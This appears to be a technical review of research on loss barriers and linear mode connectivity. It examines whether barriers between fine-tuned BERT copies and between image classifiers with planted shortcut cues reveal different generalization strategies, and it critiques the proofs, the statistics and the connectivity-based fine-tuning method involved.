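4. Sort the models into groups by these numbers. With more than one number per model, each model becomes a point in a small space, and the groups are clumps of points.

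$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

Giving every model the same number would make the sum zero but would be useless, so the method requires the numbers to add up to zero and their squares to add up to a fixed total.

Suppose there are four models, A, B, C and D. The links between A and B and between C and D have strength 1, and the other four links have strength 0.1. If A and B get the number 1 and C and D get −1, only the four weak links join models with different numbers, and the sum is 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6. If A and C get 1 and B and D get −1, both strong links and two weak ones join models with different numbers, and the sum is 8.8. The method therefore chooses the numbers that put A with B and C with D. In practice, the best numbers can be found without trying every option, because they come directly from the Laplacian, a matrix computed from the table of links. The course text *Spectral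 Clustering* presents the Laplacian as the core of the method.

Spectral clustering will normally return two groups when set to find two, whether or not the models divide naturally. *Clustering Based on Pairwise Distances* (2009) proves that the method works well for a large number of points in ordinary space, but convexity gaps don't behave like ordinary distances. Two models can each have a gap of zero to a third and still have a large gap between them, as in the valley with a bend. So the proof doesn't apply here, and the evidence that the groups are real has to come from the gaps themselves.

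Juneja and colleagues give that evidence as a heat map, a grid with one row and one column per model and a colour for each gap. When they sorted the MNLI copies by lexical overlap score, the map showed blocks of connected models. They also report no sharp division between the gaps within clusters and those across clusters, so the separation between the two clusters is a matter of degree. They call the clusters basins, meaning groups of models that are better connected to each other than to the rest. The clustering doesn't test whether the models in a group meet the definition of an ε-convex basin.

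Each cluster has a centre in the space of the new numbers. A model's distance to one centre minus its distance to the other measures how firmly it belongs to its cluster. This difference has a correlation of 0.67 with the lexical overlap score, so it accounts for about 45% of the variation in the scores. The result does not seem to depend on the sample of 512 examples. With 256, the correlation was 0.65 and every model stayed in its original cluster.

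### The two clusters on MNLI

On MNLI, 88 of the 100 copies fell into one cluster and 12 into the other. The table gives the average scores of the clusters for all three tasks, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Models and test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI models on MNLI | Accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| MNLI models on HANS, lexical overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
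| QQP models on QQP | F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP models on PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA models on sentences from the same papers | MCC | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA models on sentences from other papers | MCC | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

The two MNLI clusters differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on MNLI, or about 50 of the 9,815 validation examples. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, accuracy is three times as high in the larger cluster. All 12 models in the smaller cluster score at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, and the best of them gets about 16% right.

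The clusters overlap on HANS. If the scores in the larger cluster roughly follow a bell curve, about one in ten of its models also scores below 16%. Juneja and colleagues claim only that the clusters account for some of the models with very low scores, and they add that models in the larger cluster near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one. A model in the larger cluster may therefore rely heavily on word overlap, as a model in the smaller cluster almost certainly does.

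By these numbers, about one in eight fine-tuning runs with new seeds ends up in the smaller cluster. The chance that at least one of ten runs does is about 72%. This is quite far from the path independence that the Alignment Forum post inferred from the success of averaging, at least for this version of BERT on this task.

### Why the larger cluster counts as syntax-aware

Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware, although the larger cluster also relies on a shortcut, the constituent heuristic. The larger cluster does better on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but the copies that scored well on the constituent part tended to be in the smaller cluster.

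They explain this by what each shortcut requires of a model. To apply the lexical overlap heuristic, a model only needs to know which words occur in the two sentences, so it can ignore word order and treat each sentence as a "bag of words". To apply the constituent heuristic to "If the artist slept, the actor ran", a model must recognize that "the artist slept" is a complete clause within the longer sentence. Only a model that has learned to find clauses can make the mistake of overusing that knowledge. On this reading, a high score on the constituent examples may be a sign that a model has not learned syntax. Copies with high constituent scores also tended to do worse on MNLI, which fits this explanation.

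The difficulty is that the heuristics are nested. All the words of "the artist slept" also occur in the premise, so a model that strictly followed word overlap would get the constituent examples wrong too. Something else must explain why the smaller cluster does better on them. Its models may react to single words such as "if" and "unless", which often signal that a clause is not being asserted. This would require no grammar, and it would fit the finding of McCoy, Min and Linzen that premises with "unless" were the only type of constituent example on which their copies varied widely. But this is a guess that Juneja and colleagues did not test.

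Juneja and colleagues considered another explanation, that the clusters differ in whether the models use the position of words at all. If so, the clusters should also differ on the subsequence heuristic, which depends on word order but not on grammar. Juneja and colleagues rejected this explanation because the clusters predicted subsequence scores poorly. This test is weak, though, because all 100 copies do badly on the subsequence examples, leaving so little variation that even a real difference in the use of word order might hardly show.

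*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later used two methods to compare the high and low scorers on lexical overlap among the same 100 models. One is stitching, which runs a sentence through the first layers of one model and passes the result to the remaining layers of another. If the combined model still performs well, the two models represent sentences in compatible ways at that layer. The other, centred kernel alignment, scores how similar two models' activations are on the same inputs. Both methods located the difference in BERT's later layers. The early layers of both groups seem to compute the same generally useful features, but the last layers use them differently in each group.

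These results make it more likely that the two groups differ in their computation and not just in their scores. But the paper's description of dividing the copies by HANS score and dividing them by connectivity as "essentially equivalent" is too strong, because the correlation is 0.67 and the clusters overlap.

### Duplicate questions and grammatical sentences

The QQP models also formed two clusters, and a model's position relative to the cluster centres correlated with its PAWS-QQP score at 0.64, nearly as strongly as on MNLI. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's predicted duplicates that are correct with the share of actual duplicates it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

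The two clusters average 0.436 and 0.424 on PAWS-QQP, just over one point apart, and the best model in the smaller cluster comes within 0.6 standard deviations of the larger cluster's average. Both averages are also poor, since a model that always answered "duplicate" would score 0.44 on a test set where 28% of the pairs were duplicates. The MNLI clusters clearly differ in how much they depend on word overlap, but the QQP clusters could both be failing on rearranged words, one slightly more often than the other.

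The clusters are seven standard deviations apart on QQP itself, compared with 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues conclude that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the two clusters, and they leave the search for a better description to later work. Their data on duplicate questions are therefore stronger evidence that separate clusters exist than evidence of what the strategies are.

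On CoLA there were almost no barriers. One model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial gaps, so spectral clustering put it in a cluster of its own. This model scored highest on sentences from other linguistics papers, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.576, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The others averaged 0.537, which puts this model 2.6 standard deviations above them.

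On sentences from the same papers as the training data, the outlier scored about the same as the other models. It was 0.6 standard deviations from them according to the text, but 0.06 according to the table. The text probably has a misplaced decimal point, since the averages in the table (0.601 and 0.600, with a standard deviation of 0.017) work out to 0.06. The smaller figure also better supports the argument of Juneja and colleagues, who use the outlier as their best evidence that clusters reflect out-of-distribution behaviour and not general quality.

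If connectivity had nothing to do with generalization, there would be about a 2% chance that the one disconnected model would also be the best of the 48. A disconnected model that came last would presumably have counted as evidence too, which raises the chance to about 4%. The result is therefore suggestive, but a second run of 48 models might have no outlier. Juneja and colleagues think luck probably determines whether a second cluster appears in such a small set.

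On MNLI and QQP, the models in the smaller cluster generalize worse, but on CoLA the lone outlier generalizes best. So a cluster's size doesn't indicate whether its strategy is good. Deciding whether to keep a disconnected model still requires a diagnostic set or some other test.

### Movement between clusters during training

To test whether the models in the smaller cluster simply needed more training, Juneja and colleagues used copies of the QQP models saved after 15,000 steps, after 25,000, and at the end of training, after 34,110. They computed the gaps between the saved models and tracked each model's position relative to the two cluster centres.

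With further training, models in the smaller cluster that lay near the boundary tended to drift towards the larger cluster, and some crossed over. Models near the middle of either cluster moved closer to its centre, including those with the worse PAWS-QQP scores.

Juneja and colleagues infer that the clusters are separate local minima that can trap a training run. They also infer that developers may be able to tell early in training which shortcut the finished model will follow, which would let them stop bad runs and save most of the compute those runs would use.

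The evidence for early prediction is limited because the first saved copy dates from 44% of the way through training. The results don't show whether the clusters exist after, say, the first 5%. Even at 44%, a model near the boundary could still end up on either side, so the prediction works best for models already well inside a cluster.

The evidence for trapping is also incomplete, because fine-tuning normally reduces the size of the training steps as it goes on, so a model moves less towards the end whether or not a barrier is in its way. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues had ruled out a similar objection with a fresh full-length run, but Juneja and colleagues did not try this on the QQP models. If models near the centre of the smaller cluster stayed there through a fresh run at full step size, that would be much stronger evidence of trapping.

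### Why text might differ from images

Juneja and colleagues offer two untested explanations for the contrast with image classification. The first is that image classifiers may identify objects mostly by combining local textures and curves, which may leave few distinct strategies to learn. Judging whether one sentence follows from another, however, can require the structure of the whole sentence, and a model can either learn that structure or manage without it. The second is that image classifiers in the usual experiments behave almost like linear models early in training. A linear model with a standard loss has a convex loss surface, so all runs would move toward the same region before the surface became more complicated.

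"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" interprets pretraining as a bias towards certain basins: a single basin for image models and a small number for BERT, with the seed determining which one a BERT model ends up in. Further experiments in the paper suggest that this depends on the model, since the barriers were smaller in larger versions of BERT and the clusters disappeared in a model with longer pretraining. The paper also acknowledges that its set of tasks is narrow. MNLI and QQP both involve classifying the relationship between two sentences, and CoLA, the only task in a different format, produced just one disconnected model.

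## The claim that a barrier implies a different mechanism

While Juneja and colleagues were studying BERT, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), they conjecture that two trained models rely on different mechanisms whenever no straight line of low loss can join them. They cite the BERT clusters as supporting evidence from text. In their own experiments, they planted shortcuts in the data, so they knew in advance what each model might be relying on.

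### Mechanistic similarity

In many photo collections, the background is a good clue to the object. Suppose most cows in a training set stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier can reach a low loss by recognizing either the animal's shape or the background. A test set with the same bias won't show which one it uses, but photos of cows on sand will.

Lubana and colleagues turn this test into a definition. They assume that each image comes from a list of independent hidden variables, such as shape and background, and that a fixed process turns the list into an image and its label. They also assume that each image has only one possible list behind it. The definition then takes four steps:

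- A unit intervention sets one variable on the list to a chosen value and leaves the others alone.
- A counterfactual image is what the process produces from the altered list, for example the same cow on sand.
- A model is invariant to an intervention if its loss on the counterfactual images, averaged over the possible values of the altered variable, equals its loss on the originals.
- Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

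In symbols, a model f with weights θ is invariant to the intervention A_i on variable i if

$$L\big(f(D;\theta)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[L\big(f(\mathcal{E}(D;A_i^{\alpha});\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where D is the dataset, α is the value given to the variable, and $\mathcal{E}$ produces the counterfactual images. A classifier that looks only at the background is invariant to changes of shape but not to changes of background, and a shape classifier is the reverse, so the two are dissimilar. Two shape classifiers with different weights are similar. A classifier that uses both attributes is similar to none of these.

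"Mechanism" has a narrower meaning here than usual, covering only what a model's outputs depend on and not the computation inside it. Two shape classifiers count as similar even if one relies on the legs and the other on the head, unless the list of attributes separates legs from head. Whether two models count as similar therefore depends on how finely the data is divided into attributes, and with a long enough list, almost any two models will differ somewhere. If two models have a barrier between them but respond alike to every intervention tried, a defender of the conjecture can always blame an untested attribute. This makes the conjecture hard to refute on natural data, where nobody has the full list.

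Lubana and colleagues also state that testing one variable at a time is enough, since a model that is invariant to each of two interventions must be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that the model ignores the variable on every input, including images already altered by another intervention. But their definition requires only that the loss on one dataset stay unchanged, and under that definition the statement can fail. Suppose three attributes each predict the label perfectly, and a model predicts the label that most of them indicate. Changing any one attribute leaves the prediction unchanged, but changing two can reverse it. This matters little for their experiments, where each image has only two attributes to vary.

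### Planting a shortcut

For their main dataset, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels, called the cue, to CIFAR-10 pictures, at a position that depended on the picture's class. They made a harder version from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. A third dataset, called Dominoes, joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing whose type corresponded to the CIFAR-10 picture's class.

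Neural networks tend to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label, and a box in a fixed place is much easier to learn than the shape of a ship. A network that trains on images with the cue therefore comes to rely on it. By varying the share of training images that had the cue, the researchers could control how tempting the shortcut was. Four test sets then show what a finished model relies on:

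| Test images | What changes | A model that relies only on the box | A model that relies only on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | Nothing | Does well | Does well |
| Without cue | No box | Does badly | Does well |
| Random cue | Box in a random place | Does badly | Does well |
| Random image | Box stays, object comes from another class | Does well | Guesses |

On the random images, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates, so a high score there is a bad sign.

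### Curved paths between different mechanisms

According to Proposition 2 of the paper, two models that both fit the training data but use different mechanisms are joined by a continuous path of low loss if they have enough neurons. If this is right, a model can reach a different mechanism without crossing high loss, provided that the path may bend.

Lubana and colleagues derive the proposition from two earlier theorems, but only one of them supports it. The other, by Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, assumes that the smallest network that can fit the data perfectly has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. Adding one neuron to each layer then joins all the reorderings into a single connected region of zero loss. But reorderings of one solution all compute the same function, so this theorem can't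 provide a path from a background classifier to a shape classifier. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* restates the theorem without the assumption of a single solution.

The other theorem does cover models that compute different functions, but it needs a very wide network. Nguyen's 2019 result required a first hidden layer with two neurons for every training example. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowers this to one more neuron than there are examples, and shows that one neuron fewer can be too few in a network with a single hidden layer. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means 50,001 neurons.

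An extra neuron can allow a flat path to join networks with different mechanisms. When a layer has more neurons than there are training examples, at least one neuron's outputs on those examples are a weighted sum of the others' outputs. The other neurons can gradually take over its contribution without changing the network's outputs on the training data. Once the neuron's outgoing weights reach zero, its incoming weights can change freely without affecting the network's outputs. Repeating this step turns the first layer of one network into the first layer of the other. The outputs stay fixed only on the training examples, so they may change completely on other inputs along the path.

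The theorem covers fully connected networks, not the convolutional ones in the experiments, so for those the evidence is empirical. Lubana and colleagues trained two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, with and without the cue, and looked for a curved path between the two kinds of model:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models, and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the path. Training θ₁₂ by the method of Garipov and colleagues gave paths without a barrier between models with different mechanisms. The straight line between the same models had a barrier, even after permutation alignment by activation matching.

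The loss was flat along the curved paths only on the kind of data used to find them. On the counterfactual images, the models along a path behaved differently. Lubana and colleagues use the term "mechanistic connectivity" only for paths along which the loss is also flat on all the counterfactual datasets, and they found no such paths between models with different mechanisms.

### What the conjecture claims

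Under Conjecture 1, two models that minimize the loss on a dataset must be mechanistically dissimilar if the straight line between them has a loss barrier that remains after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the neurons. The conjecture allows mechanistically dissimilar models to have no barrier between them.

Two models without a barrier between them can still have different mechanisms. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example both x₁ and x₂ equal the correct answer. Model A has the weights (1, 0) and model B has (0, 1). A mixture of the two has the weights (α, 1 − α) and also gives the correct answer on every training example, so there is no barrier. But A relies entirely on x₁ and B entirely on x₂, so changing only x₁ would change A's output and not B's. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear systems in general. They add that their claims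 don't rule out linear connections between models with different mechanisms, though they expect such cases to be rare in practice.

The direction of the claim changed between versions of the work. *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, a 2022 workshop paper by Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, claimed the converse, that linearly connected models are mechanistically similar. The abstract of the 2023 paper says that the researchers "demonstrate" the new direction, but the main text calls it a conjecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still reports it as a conjecture.

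Allowing for symmetries also makes the conjecture harder to apply. Researchers can't try every order of the neurons, so they align the networks as well as they can and treat any remaining barrier as real.

### What the proof for a small network covers

Lubana and colleagues prove a related theorem for a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

$$f(x;W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\; w_i\cdot x)$$

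Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the average over all its neurons.

Suppose two such networks, A and B, both fit the training data exactly, and for some example a neuron receives 2 in A and −2 in B. It outputs 2 in A and 0 in B, which average to 1. In the network halfway between them, the neuron receives 0 and outputs 0, so it falls short by 1. A neuron in a mixed network never outputs more than the mix of its two original outputs, and it outputs less exactly when it is on in one network and off in the other. All neurons count positively towards the average, so the shortfalls can't cancel, and any shortfall makes the mixed network's output too low. The loss is therefore flat along the line between A and B if and only if each neuron is on for the same examples in both networks.

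The next part of the theorem concerns attributes of different complexity. A single threshold on the simplest attribute separates the two labels, while the values of a more complex attribute fall into five bands with alternating labels, which the network needs several breaks to separate. Lubana and colleagues argue that neurons that pick out such bands are active on a different share of the examples than the neurons of a network that uses the simple attribute, so no reordering can match the two sets of neurons. Models that rely on attributes of different complexity can therefore never be linearly connected.

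The paper presents this as a proof of the conjecture in a simplified setting, but the theorem runs the other way. It starts from a difference in mechanism and arrives at a barrier, whereas the conjecture starts from a barrier and arrives at a difference. To prove the conjecture for this small network, one would have to show that two models with the same mechanism always match, neuron by neuron, after some reordering. Lubana and colleagues observed this but did not prove it. They trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on artificial data that contained a simple attribute, a complex one, or both:

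| Models compared | Linearly connected? |
|---|---|
| Simple attribute only, and both attributes | Yes, without reordering |
| Complex attribute only, two different seeds | Yes, after reordering |
| Complex attribute only, and simple attribute only | No, even after reordering |
| Complex attribute only, and both attributes | No, even after reordering |

Models trained on both attributes used only the simple one, which is why they are linearly connected to the models trained without the complex one.

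The proof also depends on every neuron adding to the output. In an ordinary network some neurons subtract from it, so a shortfall in one can offset a shortfall in another. The theorem also does not apply to two different attributes of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues accept that models relying on such attributes could be linearly connected, but argue that this would rarely happen, because training tends to pick up all equally simple attributes at once.

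### Fine-tuning on clean data

The experiments most relevant to fine-tuning start from a model that has already learned the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on images with the box cue, then fine-tuned them for another 100 passes through images without it. They varied the learning rate and then measured accuracy along the straight line between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. The results were similar on all three datasets:

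| How well the cue predicted the label in the original training | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Barrier between old and new model, on images with the cue | Behaviour on counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly | Small or medium | No | Same as before, so the model keeps the shortcut |
| Partly | Large | Yes | Different, and the new model ignores the cue |
| Perfectly | Any, even small | Yes | Different |

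A hundred passes through clean images were therefore not enough to remove the shortcut at a small or medium learning rate. The model still relied on the box whenever one appeared, because nothing in the clean data penalized this. When the cue had predicted the label perfectly, however, the original model had learned nothing about the objects themselves. It had no useful features to carry over to the clean images, so even a small learning rate led to a new mechanism.

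In every case, a barrier and a change in behaviour occurred together, as the conjecture predicts. But a large learning rate also moves the weights a long way, which could produce both effects without one implying the other. The experiments show a strong association in these settings, but not what a barrier means between two models that have moved equally far from a common starting point, as the BERT copies have.

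Lubana and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to change a model's mechanisms, and connect this with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models stay linearly connected to the model they started from. Strictly, the conjecture gives no reason to expect a shortcut to survive just because there is no barrier. The evidence that it did survive comes from the counterfactual test sets. A developer who finds no barrier between the old and new models still has to run such tests.

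Large learning rates are a poor remedy because, with only a few clean images, they make fine-tuning almost the same as training from scratch and reduce accuracy on clean images.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, a developer could change a model's mechanism by deliberately creating a barrier. Lubana and colleagues built a method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from θ_C, the model that relies on the cue, and needs a small set of clean images D_NC as well as images with the cue, D_C. It minimizes the sum of three losses:

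$$L_{\mathrm{CBFT}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(D_{NC};\theta),y\big) + L_B + \tfrac{1}{K}L_I$$

$$L_B = \mathbb{E}_t\,\Big|\lambda_B - L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(D_C;\,(1-t)\theta + t\,\theta_C),\,y\big)\Big|$$

$$L_I = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_C^k} f_r(x;\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\in D_{NC}^k} f_r(\tilde{x};\theta)\Big\|^2$$

The clean-data loss, L_CE on D_NC, is the usual classification loss and keeps the model accurate on images without the cue.

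The barrier loss, L_B, creates the barrier. At each step, the method picks a random point t on the straight line between the current model θ and the old model θ_C, usually near the middle, and measures the loss there on images with the cue. It then adjusts θ to bring that loss towards a target, λ_B, because without a target it could keep raising the loss on the line indefinitely. λ_B is 1 in all the experiments, while a model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of about 2.3.

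The invariance loss, L_I, makes the new model ignore the cue. For each of the K classes, it averages the activations f_r from the layer just before the output, once over the images with the cue and once over the clean images, and penalizes the difference between the two averages. Because it compares class averages, it doesn't need the same image with and without the cue.

To evaluate CBFT, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, some with the cue, and kept 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over three seeds, when 60% of the training images had the cue. The last row is for a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images.

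| Method | Without cue | With cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Retraining the output layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Retraining the output layer, then the whole network | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
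| Training from scratch | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.69% |

The ordinary methods do well on clean images, but they misclassify most images when the box is in the wrong place, and they mostly follow the box when the picture shows something else. CBFT is about 1.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary fine-tuning. However, its accuracy is almost the same with a box, without one, and with one in a random place, and it does no better than chance when only the box is informative. Training from scratch also avoids the shortcut, but it is much less accurate.

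Lubana and colleagues also removed the barrier loss and the invariance loss in turn, to find out how much each contributes. The table gives accuracy with a random cue, then with a random image, for models where 70% of the training images had the cue:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 27.7% / 78.6% | 12.3% / 89.8% | 42.7% / 58.7% |
| CBFT without barrier loss | 72.1% / 18.6% | 13.7% / 88.9% | 65.8% / 29.2% |
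| CBFT without invariance loss | 71.3% / 8.26% | 26.0% / 25.5% | 24.9% / 10.6% |
| CBFT | 72.3% / 8.60% | 34.7% / 21.2% | 59.2% / 12.1% |

They conclude that a model can't stop relying on the cue without the barrier loss. That is clearly true on CIFAR-100, where the method without that loss is hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, however, the invariance loss alone removes most of the reliance.

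On Dominoes, the version without the invariance loss scored 74.6% on images without the cue but only 28.2% when the correct cue was present. It had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. That counts as a different mechanism and creates the barrier that the method is meant to produce, but it is no better than the original shortcut. The barrier loss moves a model away from its old behaviour but does not favour any particular replacement.

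A network could also satisfy the barrier loss by reordering its neurons, which leaves the function it computes unchanged. The low scores on random images show that gradient descent did not do this. This supports the conjecture, but only for networks that start from the old weights and also train on clean data.

CBFT didn't always remove the shortcut. On CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of the training images, the fine-tuned model still scored 46% on random images, where guessing would give 1%. CBFT also works only for a shortcut the developer already knows about, since it needs images known to be free of the cue. The barrier loss itself needs only the old model and data like its training data, but without the other two terms nothing steers the new model towards a useful mechanism.

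## Does a barrier show a difference in strategy?

Even if every result so far is right, a barrier may not be evidence about strategy. Two models could behave identically and still have a barrier between them because their weights encode the same function differently, or because averaging the weights weakens the signals inside the mixed network. The barrier and the difference on a diagnostic set might also share a cause. If some fine-tuning runs go worse than others, the bad runs could end up far from the good ones and also rely more on shortcuts. The correlation of 0.67 between cluster position and HANS score would then indirectly measure how well training went.

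The 100 BERT copies are a good test of these explanations because they all had the same starting weights, data and amount of training.

### Sharp minima

A minimum is sharp if a tiny change in the weights raises the loss a lot. If the copies that rely on word overlap sat in sharper minima than the others, the loss would climb quickly along any line leading away from them, and the barriers would reflect the shape of each model's own minimum.

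Juneja and colleagues measured the sharpness of each copy by searching a tiny box around it for the highest loss. Inside the box, a weight w can move up or down by at most ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.00001. They took 8,192 uphill steps on MNLI examples and clipped the weights back into the box after each one. If L_max is the highest loss they found, the sharpness of a model with weights θ is

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\max} - L(\theta)}{1 + L(\theta)}$$

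For example, a loss of 0.40 at the model and 0.47 at the worst point in the box would give a sharpness of 5.

Sharpness was a poor predictor of the score on the lexical overlap part of HANS, much worse than a copy's position relative to the two clusters. Sharpness also explains the barriers poorly. A model in a sharp minimum should have a barrier to every other model, but there was little or no barrier between two of the worst copies, and the loss even fell midway between them.

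The box is so small that it shows only how steep the surface is right next to a model, so the minima could still differ in width on a larger scale. But sharpness would be a shaky explanation anyway, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. If a network's neurons output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, which changes the sharpness but not the outputs. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, mention this as a reason not to judge how well such networks generalize by how flat their minima are.

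### General quality

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. The smaller cluster might therefore contain the slightly worse models, whose weakness shows on both MNLI and HANS. To check this, Juneja and colleagues compared how far apart the clusters are on each test. The table gives the distances in standard deviations of the larger cluster, with negative numbers where the smaller cluster did better.

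| Models and test | Between the two cluster averages | From the larger cluster's average to the smaller cluster's best model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI models on MNLI | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| MNLI models on HANS, lexical overlap | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP models on QQP | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| QQP models on PAWS-QQP | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA models on sentences from the same papers | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA models on sentences from other papers | −2.60 | −2.60 |

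For the MNLI models, the two columns support opposite conclusions. The cluster averages are further apart on MNLI than on HANS, which favours the sceptic, but the smaller cluster's best model is further from the larger cluster's average on HANS, which favours Juneja and colleagues. They cite only the second comparison, which depends on the single best model out of 12, when they conclude that cluster membership predicts behaviour on HANS better than on MNLI.

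Neither comparison is precise enough to settle the matter. Every figure in the first column equals the rounded difference between the averages divided by the rounded standard deviation, so the researchers probably rounded before dividing. The standard deviation on MNLI rounds to 0.002, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025. If we allow for rounding in the averages too, the 2.50 could be anything from 1.6 to 4.0, and the 1.00 anything from 0.4 to 2.0. The HANS figures barely change. Even allowing for rounding, the QQP clusters are at least 4 standard deviations apart on QQP and at most 2.9 apart on the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, so general quality is a good explanation of the difference between them.

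On MNLI there is better evidence against the view that one cluster just contains worse models. Worse models should do worse on everything, but the smaller cluster does better on the constituent part of HANS and worse on the lexical overlap part. A difference only in how readily the copies answer "entailment" would not explain this either, because the same copies should then score high on both parts. That tendency does partly affect HANS scores, since Juneja and colleagues found that, for each heuristic, copies that did better on the examples where it fails did worse on those where it works. D'Amour and colleagues' result for the larger BERT also counts against the sceptic, since MNLI and HANS scores were almost unrelated across their 100 models.

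Juneja and colleagues measured both accuracy and convexity gaps on the validation sets of MNLI and QQP because the test labels are not public. They caution that a quirk of those examples could make accuracy and cluster membership look more closely related than they are. The relation with HANS doesn't have this weakness, and it also remained when they recomputed the gaps on the training data. A more direct test would compare copies from different clusters that have the same MNLI accuracy. They don't report one, but the clusters overlap enough in accuracy that the existing copies would allow a rough version.

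### Distance in weight space

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two models' weights, is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. When Juneja and colleagues used it in place of the convexity gap, the clusters were just as visible and also predicted HANS scores. They concede that distance might matter most for strategy and that barriers might merely keep the models apart.

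They also considered an extreme version in which there are no separate basins at all. Imagine a single round hill of high loss with every model on a circle around its foot. If the circle has radius R and two models are a distance d apart, the line between them passes the summit at a distance of

$$\sqrt{R^2 - d^2/4}$$

With R = 1, the line between two models comes no closer than 0.87 to the summit if they are 1 apart, and passes over it if they are 2 apart. The distance between the models would then completely determine the barrier.

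Juneja and colleagues reject this explanation because a given increase in the gap goes with a larger increase in distance within clusters than between them. But a single hill could produce the same pattern. Suppose its height falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the summit, reaching zero at the circle. The highest point on the line between two models is then proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the summit has height 1 and the circle has radius 1, models 1 apart have a barrier of 0.25 and models 2 apart have a barrier of 1. The barrier therefore grows faster with distance among far-apart pairs, which are mostly from different clusters. So the difference in slopes doesn't rule out a single hill, at least not one of this shape.

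Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier are often poorly correlated. They trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a small change to one network's weights at a chosen moment. When they fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks, the final distance had little or no correlation with the barrier. For a small image network trained from scratch, the barrier grew steadily with distance on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that the relationship may appear only in smaller models, but their own results don't fit this explanation well. The correlation was clearer for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematical word problems, and it was weak or absent for image transformers. The five BERT tasks didn't include MNLI or QQP, so the result doesn't overturn the close match that Juneja and colleagues found on those two.

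Large distances between models' weights don't always produce a barrier. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, pairs of models whose weights ended up 59 to 71 apart had barriers of 0.01 or less. Hepburn and colleagues found no barrier between some simple image networks whose weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. They also found deeper networks that had very similar weights but a clear barrier between them.

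So distance can't explain barriers in general, but it could still explain them for the MNLI copies. If it does, weights and strategy are still connected, since the models that end up far apart would be the ones that behave differently. But the barrier would then only be a compute-heavy way to measure distance, which we can get by subtracting one model's weights from the other's without running either model.

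### Symmetries beyond neuron order

The evidence so far is against the idea that reordered neurons cause the barriers between models with shared starting weights. Kwok and colleagues aligned pairs of image networks that had started from identical weights, and the barriers didn't shrink. For BERT and for image transformers, the best ordering their method could find was the one the neurons already had, which agrees with what Juneja and colleagues found within BERT's attention heads. The same kind of alignment does reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights, so Kwok and colleagues conclude that their pairs probably differ in function, though they admit that a better ordering might exist.

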